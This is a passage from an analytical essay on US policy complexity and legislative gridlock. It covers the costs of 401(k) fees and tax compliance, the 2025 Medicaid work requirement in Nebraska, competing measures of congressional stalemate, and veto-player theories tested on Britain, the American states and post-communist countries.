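Choosing a fund with high fees is an expensive mistake. Teles estimates that a yearly fee of 1 per cent reduces a worker's savings at retirement by about 20 per cent, and a simple calculation gives a similar result. Someone who invests $5,000 at the end of each year for 40 years and earns 5 per cent ends up with about $604,000. If fees take one percentage point of the return, the total falls by 21 per cent, to about $475,000. A fee of 0.1 per cent would reduce it by only about 2 per cent, and savers who know to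 look can now find many index funds that charge that or less.

The tax break also favours those who need it least. A $1,000 contribution to a traditional 401(k) postpones $370 of federal income tax for someone in the 37 per cent bracket, $120 for someone in the 12 per cent bracket, and nothing for someone who owes no income tax.

A programme can have complicated rules and still be easy to use. Social Security's benefit formula is complicated, but the agency does the calculation. Retirement savings accounts also have advantages, because their owners can leave the money to their children and can save more if they want to retire early.

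Vetoes explain this contrast only in part. Congress created Social Security in 1935, when the Senate already had a filibuster. The same act gave the states a large role in unemployment insurance and aid to poor children. Teles points out that southern politicians in this period could block social programmes that bypassed local administration. So one bill, facing one set of vetoes, produced a simple national pension and two complicated programmes run jointly with the states. The 401(k) is clearly a kludge, but it arose largely by accident, and nobody won concessions by threatening to block it. It is named after a clause in a 1978 tax law, and in 1980 a benefits consultant, Ted Benna, saw that employers could use the clause for workers' savings.

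### Hours, forms and misplaced blame

Teles's best-known figures are estimates that complying with the tax code takes 6.1 billion hours and costs $163 billion a year. He took them from a 2010 report by the Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

In *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code*, written for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which favours lower taxes, Brady (2026) added up the latest IRS estimates of the time spent on tax compliance. For the 2025 tax year, they come to 6.93 billion hours, worth $319.7 billion at average private-sector pay. Fees and software add at least $157.1 billion, bringing the total cost to about $477 billion.

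The two estimates don't establish that the burden has grown by a seventh since Teles wrote. When the IRS corrected its method in 2020, the reported total fell by nearly 1.8 billion hours in a single year, more than twice the difference between them. The largest item today, at 2.18 billion hours, is a form on which brokers report their customers' sales. The IRS expects 4.36 billion of these forms, so it is allowing half an hour for each, although computers presumably produce nearly all of them. I put more trust in the estimate that ordinary taxpayers spend an average of about 12 hours and $290 on a return.

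Congress has simplified some of this. In 2017 it nearly doubled the standard deduction, a fixed sum that people can subtract from their income without listing expenses, and more than 90 per cent of taxpayers now take it. The tax and spending law of 2025 kept that change but also created Trump Accounts, another kind of savings account, for children. The IRS expects families to spend about 65 million hours on the accounts' election form alone.

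Complicated policy also causes problems for governments. Teles cites research by Melissa Junge and Sheara Krvaric, who found that the many overlapping federal grants for schools make administrators focus on following rules and avoid bold changes. He also cites the New Orleans levees that failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Federal and local bodies shared responsibility for the levees, and a Senate inquiry found confusion about who was in charge. Design errors by the Army Corps of Engineers also contributed to the disaster.

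The harm to democracy is harder to measure. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler uses the phrase "submerged state" for benefits that reach people through tax breaks and private companies, so they do not notice the government's role. In a 2008 survey, she asked people whether they had ever used a government social programme, then asked about specific benefits. Of those who had used tax-favoured education accounts, 64 per cent had said no to the general question. So had 44 per cent of those receiving Social Security, which pays them every month. Hidden benefits seem easier to overlook, but people evidently don't always recognise visible ones as government help either.

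Teles thinks this confusion harms both liberals and conservatives. Liberals get little credit when a hidden programme works, and conservatives cannot trace a failure to the officials responsible when several governments and contractors share the work. People blame government in general, which adds to the distrust that Fukuyama describes.

Complexity can also keep people from getting benefits they are entitled to. In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out what exists and who qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents and appointments) and psychological costs (such as stress and stigma). The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied the closure of Social Security field offices, where people can get help with disability claims. A closure makes applying harder without changing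 who qualifies. The number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16 per cent in the surrounding areas.

### The Medicaid work requirement

The 2025 tax and spending law, passed after Teles wrote, now offers the best test of his theory. It requires many adults on Medicaid to work. Ballotpedia's *CMS releases interim final rule for Medicaid work requirements* (2026) describes the law as a budget reconciliation bill, a type that can't be filibustered, so its Republican sponsors needed no Democratic votes. If vetoes are the main source of complexity, the work requirement should have been fairly simple.

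The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, needed nearly 400 pages to tell the states how to carry out Medicaid's work requirement. Under CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or job training from January 2027. They can also meet the requirement by studying at least half-time or earning at least $580 a month. The rule exempts pregnant women, people who are medically frail, parents of children under 14 and many others. States must check all this when people apply and when they renew, and must give anyone whose status they cannot verify 30 days to respond.

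Nebraska started the Medicaid work requirement early, with new applicants in May 2026 and existing members in July. Officials expected that databases would already confirm the status of about 72 per cent of the 70,000 people affected, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been refused it. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92 per cent had failed to supply information the state requested. Another 4,434 applicants were unable to enrol for "any other reason", a category Nebraska had not explained.

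Nebraska's figures show that the state was removing people from Medicaid mostly without finding out whether they met the work requirement. Some who sent no form may not have qualified, since people who are neither working nor exempt have little reason to send one. Most Nebraskans on Medicaid already work, but that is weak evidence about those who were removed, because the state asks for documents mainly from the people its databases missed. To measure the effect of the paperwork, researchers would have to find the people who lost coverage and establish how many were working or exempt.

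Most of this complexity looks deliberate. The sponsors wanted to attach a condition to a benefit, and somebody has to check whether people meet it. Supporters argue that the work requirement will move people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, while opponents cite research finding that earlier work requirements did not increase employment (Tradeoffs, *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early*, 2026). Much of the saving depends on fewer people having Medicaid. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 5.3 million more people will be uninsured by 2034. Even if its sponsors sincerely want people to work, a burdensome rule can shrink a programme that politicians would find awkward to repeal, which fits Herd and Moynihan's subtitle, *Policymaking by Other Means*.

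Officials added to the burden where the law left them a choice. In a survey reported in Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026), 29 of 43 states planned to accept people's own declarations that they complied, but CMS wanted verification. Manatt, a consultancy, argues in *CMS' Medicaid Work Requirements Rule* that the agency also read the medical frailty exemption more narrowly than the statute's wording. Seven states planned to start early or check compliance more strictly than the law required, according to KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*.

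Vetoes did affect the timetable. The House bill first set the start for 2029, but Republican leaders could lose very few votes, and conservative members got the date moved to the end of 2026. States then had about 18 months to build systems for the new checks. Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday* reports that many states rely on outside companies for their enrolment software and do not control it directly, whereas Nebraska owns its system. These companies are a practical example of what Teles calls the kludge industry.

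State officials warned that they would not be ready, and on 13 November 2026 the administration agreed to a delay (Nather and Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump administration delays Medicaid work requirements by six months*). States may now wait until July 2027 before removing anyone from Medicaid for not meeting the work requirement. They have until 11 December to decide (Galewitz, 2026, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). Announcing the delay, a senior CMS official said that people should not have to track down documents if a state's own data could show that they were working.

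Medicaid is a joint federal and state programme, so dozens of governments have to build the checks separately. Teles would trace that arrangement to an older veto, which shaped the bargains of the last century. But a country with few vetoes can also choose a burdensome rule. Britain, for example, makes many benefit claimants document their search for work.

### Is messy policy worth the trouble?

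Bernstein accepts Teles's account of how kludges arise but thinks they are mostly a good sign. In The American Prospect he argues that every veto point is also an "initiative point", where citizens can get something started. A group that wants to change a school policy can try the local board, the governor, a state legislator, a member of Congress or a judge, and it needs to succeed with only one of them, whereas a streamlined government would give it fewer places to try.

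Bernstein also doubts that simpler policy would make politicians more accountable. A voter has one ballot and cannot use it both to reward a good pension reform and to punish a bad farm bill. In a companion blog post, *Kludgeocracy and Representation* (2013), he says that representation depends more on what politicians spend their time trying to do for people, and that they can do little without real power over policy. He is willing to accept messy laws so that politicians have that power.

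This is a fair answer to the charge that kludges are undemocratic, but it applies best to people who are already organized. Someone who loses Medicaid over an unanswered letter has, in theory, the same initiative points as a hospital association, but much less chance of using them. Bernstein also says he is not competent to judge the direct costs of complicated policy, which are a large part of Teles's case.

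Bernstein also argues, more convincingly, that a uniform rule can fall very heavily on a small group, and that a patch may be what protects them. Without its exemptions, the Medicaid requirement would be much shorter but much harsher for people with cancer. A country with many kinds of people will need some complicated rules, but its government can often choose who deals with the complexity. Under the same legal requirement, for example, Nebraska can look up a person's wages or ask that person to find and send the payslips.

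*Steven Teles on “Kludgeocracy” and the Role of Government in Society*, a libertarian reply on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy, argues instead that government is complicated because it does so many things, and that there is little evidence of less kludgeocracy in France, which is far more centralized. Teles says that the United States has more indirect and incoherent policies than any comparable country, but neither he nor his critic offers a measurement across countries. The number of functions cannot be the whole explanation, since Social Security and the savings accounts do roughly the same job.

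Teles's remedies include weakening the filibuster, sending fewer bills to more than one committee, and giving each problem to either the federal government or the states. He would also let agencies design more of the detail, because he expects people who must run a programme to keep it simple. Bernstein objects that officials would have less reason than legislators to listen to complaints. The Medicaid rule is another reason for doubt, because CMS had a great deal of freedom over the details and used some of it to demand more proof.

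A more modest proposal would have applied to that law. Teles wants the Congressional Budget Office to publish the cost of compliance for citizens and governments whenever it estimates a bill's effect on the deficit. Supporters of the work requirement could cite a saving of $325 billion, but the estimate did not count the hours claimants would spend proving they had jobs.

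## Measuring gridlock in Congress

If vetoes and polarization are making the United States harder to govern, Congress should be failing to act more often than it used to. Political scientists call it gridlock when Congress fails to act on an issue that is seriously on the legislative agenda. They disagree about how to measure it, and journalists usually just count the laws passed.

The 119th Congress began its two-year term in January 2025. By mid-October 2026 it had enacted 121 laws, the second fewest at that stage in four decades, according to DeSilver's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026). The 118th had enacted 106 by the same stage. The average from 1987 to 2009 was 440, according to *Congress has passed second-fewest laws in four decades at this point* (2026), which draws on the same Pew Research Center analysis.

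The number of laws passed fell by almost three quarters, and nearly two fifths of that drop was in ceremonial laws. DeSilver found that 65 of the 113 laws Congress had passed in 1987 by August were ceremonial, including one for National Catfish Day. Congress almost entirely stopped passing such laws in the mid-1990s. Pew counts a law as substantive if it has any practical effect. By its count, substantive laws fell from an average of 306 to 109, and ceremonial ones from 134 to 12.

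Laws have also grown longer. The Congress of 2017–18 passed 442 laws totalling 7,872 pages, while the Congress of 2021–22 passed 362 laws totalling 8,742 pages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024). But page counts don't reliably measure how much Congress does either. The Fulcrum, a news site, points out that Congress needed only two pages in 2025 to make cuts to foreign aid with enormous consequences.

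Legislators also put some policy changes into spending bills. Ryan and Minkoff argue in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process* that they do this when ordinary legislation is likely to fail, because the consequences of passing no spending bill are so extreme. A spending act counts as one law however many policy changes it contains.

The date of the count also matters. The 118th Congress enacted 168 of its 274 laws after the November 2024 election, so the total for the 119th could still rise substantially. But the main weakness of any such count is that it leaves out what people wanted Congress to do. A hundred laws might be plenty in a quiet period but far too few during a financial crisis.

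### Mayhew's important laws

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted only important laws and found 267 from 1946 to 1990. He identified them first from what journalists wrote at the end of each session about Congress's achievements, and then from later work by policy specialists, who could see which laws had turned out to matter.

Many scholars expected Congress to pass far fewer important laws under divided government. The political scientist V. O. Key had written in the 1960s that divided control "precludes" energetic government. Mayhew found an average of 12.8 important laws per Congress when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and 11.7 when control was divided. In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) calls this null result the key contribution of Mayhew's book. Mayhew attributed the variation between Congresses to factors such as the public mood, how far the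 president was into the term, and issues that divided people along lines other than left and right.

Mayhew's finding counts against blaming gridlock on divided government alone. It fits better with Krehbiel's pivot model, in which a bill needs votes from both parties whoever is president. But Mayhew's list includes only laws that passed. If a unified government wants 15 major laws and a divided one wants 30, and each passes 12, they look equally effective on the list.

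Mayhew doubted that anyone could define and count the demand for laws. But in a later book, *Partisan Balance* (2011), he followed presidents' main proposals over sixty years and found that they were more likely to pass under unified control. Party control therefore made more difference once he included failed proposals.

### Binder's stalemate rate

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, built the denominator that Mayhew had doubted, a count of the salient issues on the legislative agenda. She listed every legislative issue discussed in the New York Times's unsigned editorials and counted an issue as salient if the paper wrote about it at least four times during a Congress. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to determine whether Congress and the president had acted on it. The stalemate rate is the share of salient issues on which they had not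 acted.

On this measure, deadlock has increased since 1947, but unevenly. It averaged 40 per cent under unified government in the postwar period. In 2001–02 it was only 34 per cent, largely because 8 of the 35 salient issues arose from the attacks of September 11th and Congress acted on all of them. Without those eight, the rate would have been just under half. In 2011–12 it reached 71 per cent, tying with 1999–2000 for the highest rate in the series. The rate was almost 30 points lower in the celebrated Congress of 2009–10, which passed the Affordable Care Act and Dodd-Frank but left immigration, gun control and global warming unresolved.

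Binder estimated that deadlock rises when fewer legislators are close to the political centre and when the House and Senate disagree. She measured disagreement between the chambers by comparing their support for conference reports, the compromise texts that both must pass. The average gap ranged from 2 percentage points in 1955–56 to 11 in 1993–94. This measure probably understates recent disagreement, because party leaders now negotiate many deals themselves. Conference agreements fell from about 100 per Congress before 2001 to 7 in 2011–12, and the hardest disputes may never reach a conference agreement.

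Binder's result for divided government is weaker. Her earlier book, *Stalemate* (2003), found that divided government clearly increased deadlock. With the data extended to 2012, the estimated effect is still positive but narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It becomes significant again if she drops the Congress of 2003–04. Republicans then controlled both chambers and the presidency, yet 60 per cent of the agenda failed, which Binder attributes partly to Democratic filibusters. Because the result depends on one Congress out of 33, it is a poor basis for a strong claim in either direction.

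One objection to the stalemate rate is that a newspaper's editorial board decides what counts as a demand. The Times has a liberal board, and a senator who opposes gun control would not consider its absence a failure. Binder checked whether the paper had changed its habits and found that it published about as many editorials a day as before, yet the number of salient issues rose markedly in several recent Congresses. She suggests that new problems such as cyber security had appeared and that old ones kept returning because Congress had not dealt with them.

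The returning issues greatly affect the calculation. Suppose three Congresses face the agendas below, and settling an issue takes one important law.

| Congress | Issues on the agenda | Important laws | Stalemate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| B | 30 | 12 | 60% |
| C | 24 (18 left over from B, 6 new) | 6 | 75% |

B is twice as productive as A by Mayhew's method but more gridlocked by Binder's. Both results are correct for what each method measures. C passed as many important laws as A and dealt with every new problem it faced, but its stalemate rate is much higher because it inherited 18 old problems. If B's leaders had combined their 12 measures into two omnibus bills, Mayhew's count would have fallen to 2, while the stalemate rate would have stayed at 60 per cent.

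Binder (2015) argued that Congress's ability to solve problems had recently fallen to new lows. The slides *Legislating in polarized times* (2018) extend the gridlock series only to 2015–16, before Donald Trump's first term, so the series cannot be used to rank later Congresses.

### What majority parties set out to do

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee drew their list of demands from the majority party rather than a newspaper. They identified each majority's priorities from its leaders' speeches at the start of a Congress and from the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for favoured bills. For priorities from 1985 to 2018, they judged whether the party got most, some or none of what it wanted.

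Roughly half of the priorities produced no law. That share did not rise steadily as the parties polarized, and most of the successes had substantial support from the minority party. Laws like the Affordable Care Act, which passed with no Republican votes, are exceptions.

Some bills failed because the majority party was divided, not because the minority blocked them. In 2017 Republicans tried to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act with a bill that could not be filibustered and needed only a simple majority in the Senate. They held 52 seats, but the bill failed because three Republican senators voted against it.

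Curry and Lee's steady success rate and Binder's rising stalemate rate can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Much of Binder's increase had happened by 2000, and her worst two Congresses, twelve years apart, had the same score. The two lists of demands can also differ, because an editorial board may keep asking for immigration reform long after party leaders give up on it. Comparing the lists issue by issue would show how often leaders drop an unsolved problem.

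### The 119th Congress

Republicans avoided a filibuster of the most important law of the 119th Congress, the tax and spending law of July 2025, by passing it through budget reconciliation. Congress starts this procedure by adopting a budget resolution, in which it instructs committees to change taxes or spending by certain amounts. Senate rules limit debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it. The 2025 law, which contains the Medicaid work requirement, passed the Senate when Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

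The Byrd rule limits what Congress can pass through reconciliation. Any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and keeping that provision then takes 60 votes. This favours laws that change spending or taxes over laws that change rules. *The Sandcastle Presidency*, from Wake Up To Politics, notes that the 2025 reconciliation law paid for much more immigration enforcement but did not codify any changes to immigration policy.

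Republicans used reconciliation again in June 2026 to pass the Secure America Act (Rykowski, 2026, *Trump Signs Border-security Reconciliation Bill. What's in It?*). The act gave immigration agencies nearly $70 billion and passed the House by 214 votes to 212 (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda*). The Senate also needs only a simple majority to overturn a recent regulation or cancel approved spending. Congress passed 23 laws overturning Biden-era regulations and one withdrawing $9 billion from foreign aid and public broadcasting. Including the two reconciliation laws, the minority had no power to filibuster 26 of the 121 laws passed by October, or more than a fifth.

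Congress handled routine funding much worse. Annual spending bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and agencies must close many of their operations if the money runs out. In October 2025 Democrats withheld their votes to try to extend health insurance subsidies. WKBW, a Buffalo television station, reported that the resulting shutdown lasted 43 days, the longest in American history. It ended after eight members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted with Republicans.

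A second, partial shutdown ended in February 2026 with a House vote of 217 to 214, which completed 11 of the 12 annual spending bills (Associated Press' *House passes bill to end the partial government shutdown* (2026)). Democrats refused to support the remaining bill, for the Department of Homeland Security, without changes to enforcement after two American citizens died in shootings during immigration operations in Minneapolis in January. This caused a third shutdown, confined to that department, and Republicans eventually funded the immigration agencies alone through the Secure America Act. Democrats' veto delayed the money for months, but the law did not include the changes they wanted.

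These shutdowns are better evidence of dysfunction than a low number of laws, because closing government offices is hardly anyone's preferred policy. Each side blames the other. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *Republicans Pass Legislation to End Democrat Shutdown and Fully Fund Border Security* (2026) attributes all three to Democrats, though a shutdown happens only when each side prefers it to the other's offer.

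A low total can also mean that a government wants few laws. In February 2026 Trump told Fox Business Network that Congress had already passed everything he needed for four years, and he was making much of his policy by executive order. By the summer, however, he wanted a voter identification bill that Democrats were blocking, and he pressed Republican senators to abolish the legislative filibuster. Some responded by putting their positions in writing, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Republicans had already changed Senate practice in autumn 2025 to allow group confirmation of lower-level nominees, but they kept the 60-vote requirement for legislation.

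After losing the November election, Republicans considered a third reconciliation bill, with $350 billion for defence. Rosenberg (2026), in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, reports that hours of meetings in the Senate produced no clear plan. The chairman of the House Budget Committee said the bill would fail in the House unless it also cut spending, but cuts were likely to divide the party again. Attendance was also poor, with nine House Republicans missing every vote in one week. Like the health bill of 2017, this bill stalled without a Democratic filibuster.

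At the end of November, Congress's unfinished business also included the farm bill, the annual defence policy bill, faster permits for construction projects and a ban on share trading by members of Congress, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). Congress had until 11 December to prevent another shutdown. Passing none of these bills would barely change the number of laws enacted, but it would raise a stalemate rate that included them.

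### Divided government after the midterms

Democrats took both chambers of Congress from Republicans in November 2026 (Miller 2026, *Balance of power latest*). They will control both for the first time since 2023 (Grisales and McDaniel 2026, *Democrats win full control of Congress*). They won at least 258 House seats (Associated Press 2026, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*), which leaves them at most 32 short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

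The 60-vote requirement is less secure than it was under the Republicans. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) explains that Democrats need 51 votes to change it, because Vance would break a tie against them. With 56 seats, they can lose five votes, and at least four of their senators have publicly opposed abolition. Narrower changes, such as exempting certain kinds of bill or making opponents speak continuously on the floor, have more support. Any of these would matter mainly after January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

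The new Congress will test the two older theories. Mayhew's averages suggest that it should pass nearly as many important laws as a unified government would. Binder's work suggests more deadlock, although the two chambers may differ less because the same party controls both. One Congress will not be enough to show which theory is right, particularly if a crisis forces both parties to act, as in 2001.

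### Rising stalemate and political decay

The evidence that gridlock has worsened is reasonably good but depends on the measure. Binder's rate rose over the second half of the twentieth century and has exceeded 60 per cent several times since. Congress now passes fewer substantive laws, though laws have also grown longer. The Fulcrum reports that the political scientist Dmitrii Lebedev found that the 118th Congress passed fewer major laws than any other in the modern era. But the majority parties that Curry and Lee studied failed about as often in the 1980s as in the 2010s.

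The number of veto points cannot by itself explain the rise in stalemate. The stalemate rate doubled between 2001–02 and 2011–12, although the Constitution stayed the same and the Senate still needed 60 votes to end a filibuster. Over that period, the parties moved further apart and the minority used its powers more often. This fits Tsebelis's emphasis on the distance between veto players and supports Fukuyama's view that polarization turned old checks into obstacles.

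Gridlock since 2000 seems to be a continuation of the same process. Binder estimated her model on the years 1947 to 2000 and used it to predict the next six Congresses. Its average error was about one failed issue per Congress. That average overstates the model's accuracy, because it predicted three of the six well and missed the other three, including 2011–12, when deadlock was worse than expected. Mayhew thought that most such imbalances in American politics prove short-lived or correctable. The shutdowns of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against an early recovery, but they do not show that recovery is impossible.

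Whether deadlock is a sign of political decay depends on its cause, which a stalemate rate does not measure. The rate counts deadlock caused by divided voters, which Fukuyama would not call decay, in the same way as deadlock that protects an entrenched group. Close competition between the parties is a simpler explanation for some of the deadlock. Lee has shown that the parties' margins in Congress since 1980 have been about half as large as in the preceding half-century. A party that expects to win full control at the next election has less reason to compromise now, even if no entrenched group is protecting itself.

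The rate can understate decay as well as overstate it. For example, Binder scored the 2012 federal highway law as a success. Congress had traditionally renewed highway programmes for about six years at a time, but after they expired in 2009 it kept them running with a series of temporary extensions. The parties could not agree on raising the fuel tax, so the 2012 law lasted two years and left open how to pay for roads afterwards.

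## Whether more vetoes cause weaker government

We can't test Fukuyama's claim that extra vetoes weaken a government by experiment, but we can check it indirectly. If it is true, a government's capacity should fall after it acquires more vetoes and recover when a leader gets around them, as President Trump did in 2025. Governments with few vetoes should also perform better than governments with many.

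### The date of the decline

The constitutional checks are much older than the decline Fukuyama wants to explain. In a January 2026 debate with Cowen, published by The UnPopulist, he said that American state capacity grew from the Pendleton Act of 1883 through the New Deal, peaked in the late 1960s and has fallen since. As evidence of the peak, he cited NASA's 1969 moon landing, which met a goal President John F. Kennedy had set in 1961. He also noted that Americans built the Hoover Dam and the Golden Gate Bridge within a few years in the 1930s. The country already had two chambers of Congress, a presidential veto and a Supreme Court at the time, and ending a filibuster took a larger Senate majority than it does now.

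Something newer must therefore have made the old checks more harmful, or done the damage without them. Polarization may explain later gridlock in Congress, but it came too late to have started the decline. By Fukuyama's own account, the parties began to separate in the late 1980s, about twenty years after the peak.

New procedures fit the date better. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Fukuyama told Cowen that as many as 17 federal agencies have to approve a big project, that nobody is in charge, and that the average assessment runs to thousands of pages. He exaggerates the length, since the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages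 without appendices. The reviews still took four and a half years on average.

Much else changed around 1970, however. NASA received more than 4 per cent of federal spending in the mid-1960s and gets less than 1 per cent today, so the space programme slowed partly because the government chose to fund less. Cowen also doubts that there has been a general decline, and thinks most state governments are much better than they were 40 or 50 years ago. He relies mainly on his experience of living in Virginia, while Fukuyama relies on a list of famous structures. Neither has a consistent measure of government capacity from the 1960s to the present, which they would need to settle the point.

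### Britain and the American states

Britain has few of the formal vetoes that Fukuyama blames, yet British ministers complain about delay in much the same terms. In December 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, whose party had won a majority of more than 150 seats, told a committee of MPs that regulations, consultations and arm's-length bodies slowed everything he tried to do. Parliament authorized the first stage of HS2, a high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, in 2017. Jon Thompson, chair of the company building it, said in 2024 that the project had needed 8,276 consents from other public bodies. The company was also spending more than £100 million on a structure to protect bats from trains.

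This is hard to reconcile with Fukuyama's 2013 argument, which presented a parliamentary system as the cure. It fits his 2026 version, which blames accumulated procedure. But if he praised Britain for lacking vetoes and then counted every British planning consent as a veto, his theory would be almost impossible to refute. It is better to distinguish vetoes from procedures. British governments can remove a procedure more easily than American ones can, but they may choose not to, because each procedure protects something that voters or ministers value.

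A formal veto is more clearly to blame in the European Union, where a single member state can block a foreign policy decision. Fukuyama complained that Slovakia alone could prevent the EU from helping Ukraine. Cowen treated Europe's military weakness as a failure of state capacity, while Fukuyama attributed it to political choices and badly designed institutions. They disagree partly about what "state capacity" means, because Fukuyama does not count a veto that prevents a decision as a failure of state capacity.

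The American states offer a closer comparison than foreign countries do. Every state has an elected governor and courts that can strike down laws, and every state except Nebraska has a two-chamber legislature. Yet Cowen considers Virginia and Utah well governed and California and Louisiana badly governed. Sitaraman cites research finding that states with higher government capacity had fewer deaths early in the Covid pandemic.

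California also shows why formal veto players are a poor guide. Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, so the state has few veto players in Tsebelis's sense, but building there is notoriously slow. Fukuyama blames the state's practice of letting private citizens sue to enforce environmental law. One such suit led a judge to freeze enrolment at the University of California, Berkeley, on the grounds that more students would harm the environment. The legislature undid the freeze in March 2022, less than two weeks after the state's highest court had let it stand. But the legislature took until 2025 to exempt much urban housing from the environmental law, which dates from 1970. A government with few veto players can evidently remove an obstacle quickly once its leaders want to, but it can also leave one in place for half a century.

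Cowen prefers a simpler explanation, that states do well when two parties really compete for power. But Utah, which he cites as well governed, has been under Republican control for decades. Shikha Dalmia, who moderated the debate, objected that the two national parties compete fiercely and produce gridlock. Competition may help more in a state where the winning party can act than in Congress, where the losing party can still obstruct.

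### Measuring constraints across countries

Two or three places differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of vetoes, so political economists have looked for patterns across many countries. A common measure comes from *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, by the management scholar Witold Henisz (2000). His index runs from 0, for a ruler who can change policy at will, towards 1 as change becomes less feasible. It combines the number of institutions that can veto a change with how much the parties controlling them differ.

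Suppose a country has an executive and a one-chamber legislature with unrelated preferences. Henisz places them and the status quo at ¼, ½ and ¾ on a line from 0 to 1, in each of the six possible orders. In two of the orders, the status quo is in the middle, so the executive and the legislature want to move policy in opposite directions and nothing can pass. Henisz scores each of these as 1. In the other four, they want to move policy in the same direction, and both prefer the policies on half of the line to the status quo, so each order scores ½. The average is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ½)/6, or ⅔.

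If one party controls both institutions completely, the score falls to 0, because the legislature is no longer an independent check. If control is less complete, Henisz adjusts the score for how divided the legislature is. An election can therefore change the score even if the constitution stays the same.

Henisz found that countries with higher scores had faster economic growth, and the result held under three statistical methods. He attributes this to investors avoiding places where a government can suddenly raise taxes or seize property. In *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment* (2002), he applied the idea to more than 100 countries over two centuries, measuring investment by the number of telephone handsets and the megawatts of electricity generated. Countries where policy was harder to change invested more in both telephones and electricity.

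These findings are hard to reconcile with a general rule that checks weaken a country, but they do less damage to Fukuyama's narrower claim about the United States. Placing some constraints on a dictatorship may encourage investment even if adding more checks in a rich democracy does harm, and an average across countries can hide the point where the effect reverses. Henisz also measured growth and investment, which depend on private companies as well as on officials. In his study of when countries first adopted telephones and electricity, he had too little economic data to separate the effect of political institutions from that of wealth, though he did control for income when he studied later growth in these networks.

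Henisz accepts that constraints can lock in bad policies, citing German labour law and Brazilian public finance as examples. He assumes that the benefits outweigh these losses on average, and takes his growth results as support. But an average effect does not show whether a particular American veto is worth keeping.

### How an extra veto player can speed up reform

In *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (2007), the political scientists Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky used Henisz's index to study 24 post-communist countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. These countries had to change almost everything at once. Gehlbach and Malesky argued that an additional veto player can produce a larger reform if it also gains the right to make proposals.

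Suppose market reform is measured on a scale from 0, for full state socialism, to 10. The law is at 2, the president wants 4, and parliament wants 8. If the president decides alone, reform stops at 4. If parliament has a veto and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the president will accept anything up to 6, which is as far above 4 as the existing law is below it. Parliament proposes 6, and policy moves twice as far as it would under the president alone.

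Tsebelis's rule that an extra veto player never enlarges the set of acceptable policies still holds in this example, but the extra player changes who picks from the set. The effect reverses when the players disagree about which direction to move the law. If the law is already at 5, a president acting alone would move it back to 4, but parliament's veto keeps it at 5.

To test this, Gehlbach and Malesky used the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's annual ratings of eight kinds of reform, such as price liberalization, privatization and bank regulation. They averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. Each of their 282 observations covered one country in one year, and the average rating moved by 3.8 points a year.

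In the simplest model, the estimated effect of raising a country's veto score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between observations, was roughly 1.94 − 0.038*r* points a year, where *r* is the level of reform already reached. In an unreformed economy, this increase was associated with about 2 extra points of movement a year, equal to about half the average pace. The estimated effect fell to zero at a reform level of about 51 and was negative above it. At 80, the same increase was associated with about 1 point less movement a year. In models that controlled for wealth, natural resources, distance from Western Europe and other conditions, the turning point was between 43 and 48.

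The pattern across individual reforms also supports their argument. The effect stayed positive until reform was far advanced for opening up trade and selling off small businesses, which met little resistance. It turned negative much sooner for restructuring large enterprises and regulating banks. However, the researchers counted movement in either direction, so a large reversal would look like a large reform, and they did not measure who actually controlled the agenda.

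Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) changed the mechanism in the published version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*. They argue that veto players weaken special interests that want an inefficient reform, and that they make later reversals less likely. This builds on a pattern Hellman described in *Winners Take All*, that the people who blocked further reform after communism were often its early winners, who profited from a half-reformed economy.

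Fukuyama expects more veto players to give lobbyists more chances to win, but they can also make winning harder, depending on what the lobby wants. A lobby needs only one veto player on its side to stop a bill, but it may have to win over all of them to pass a law in its own favour, and each extra veto player makes that more expensive.

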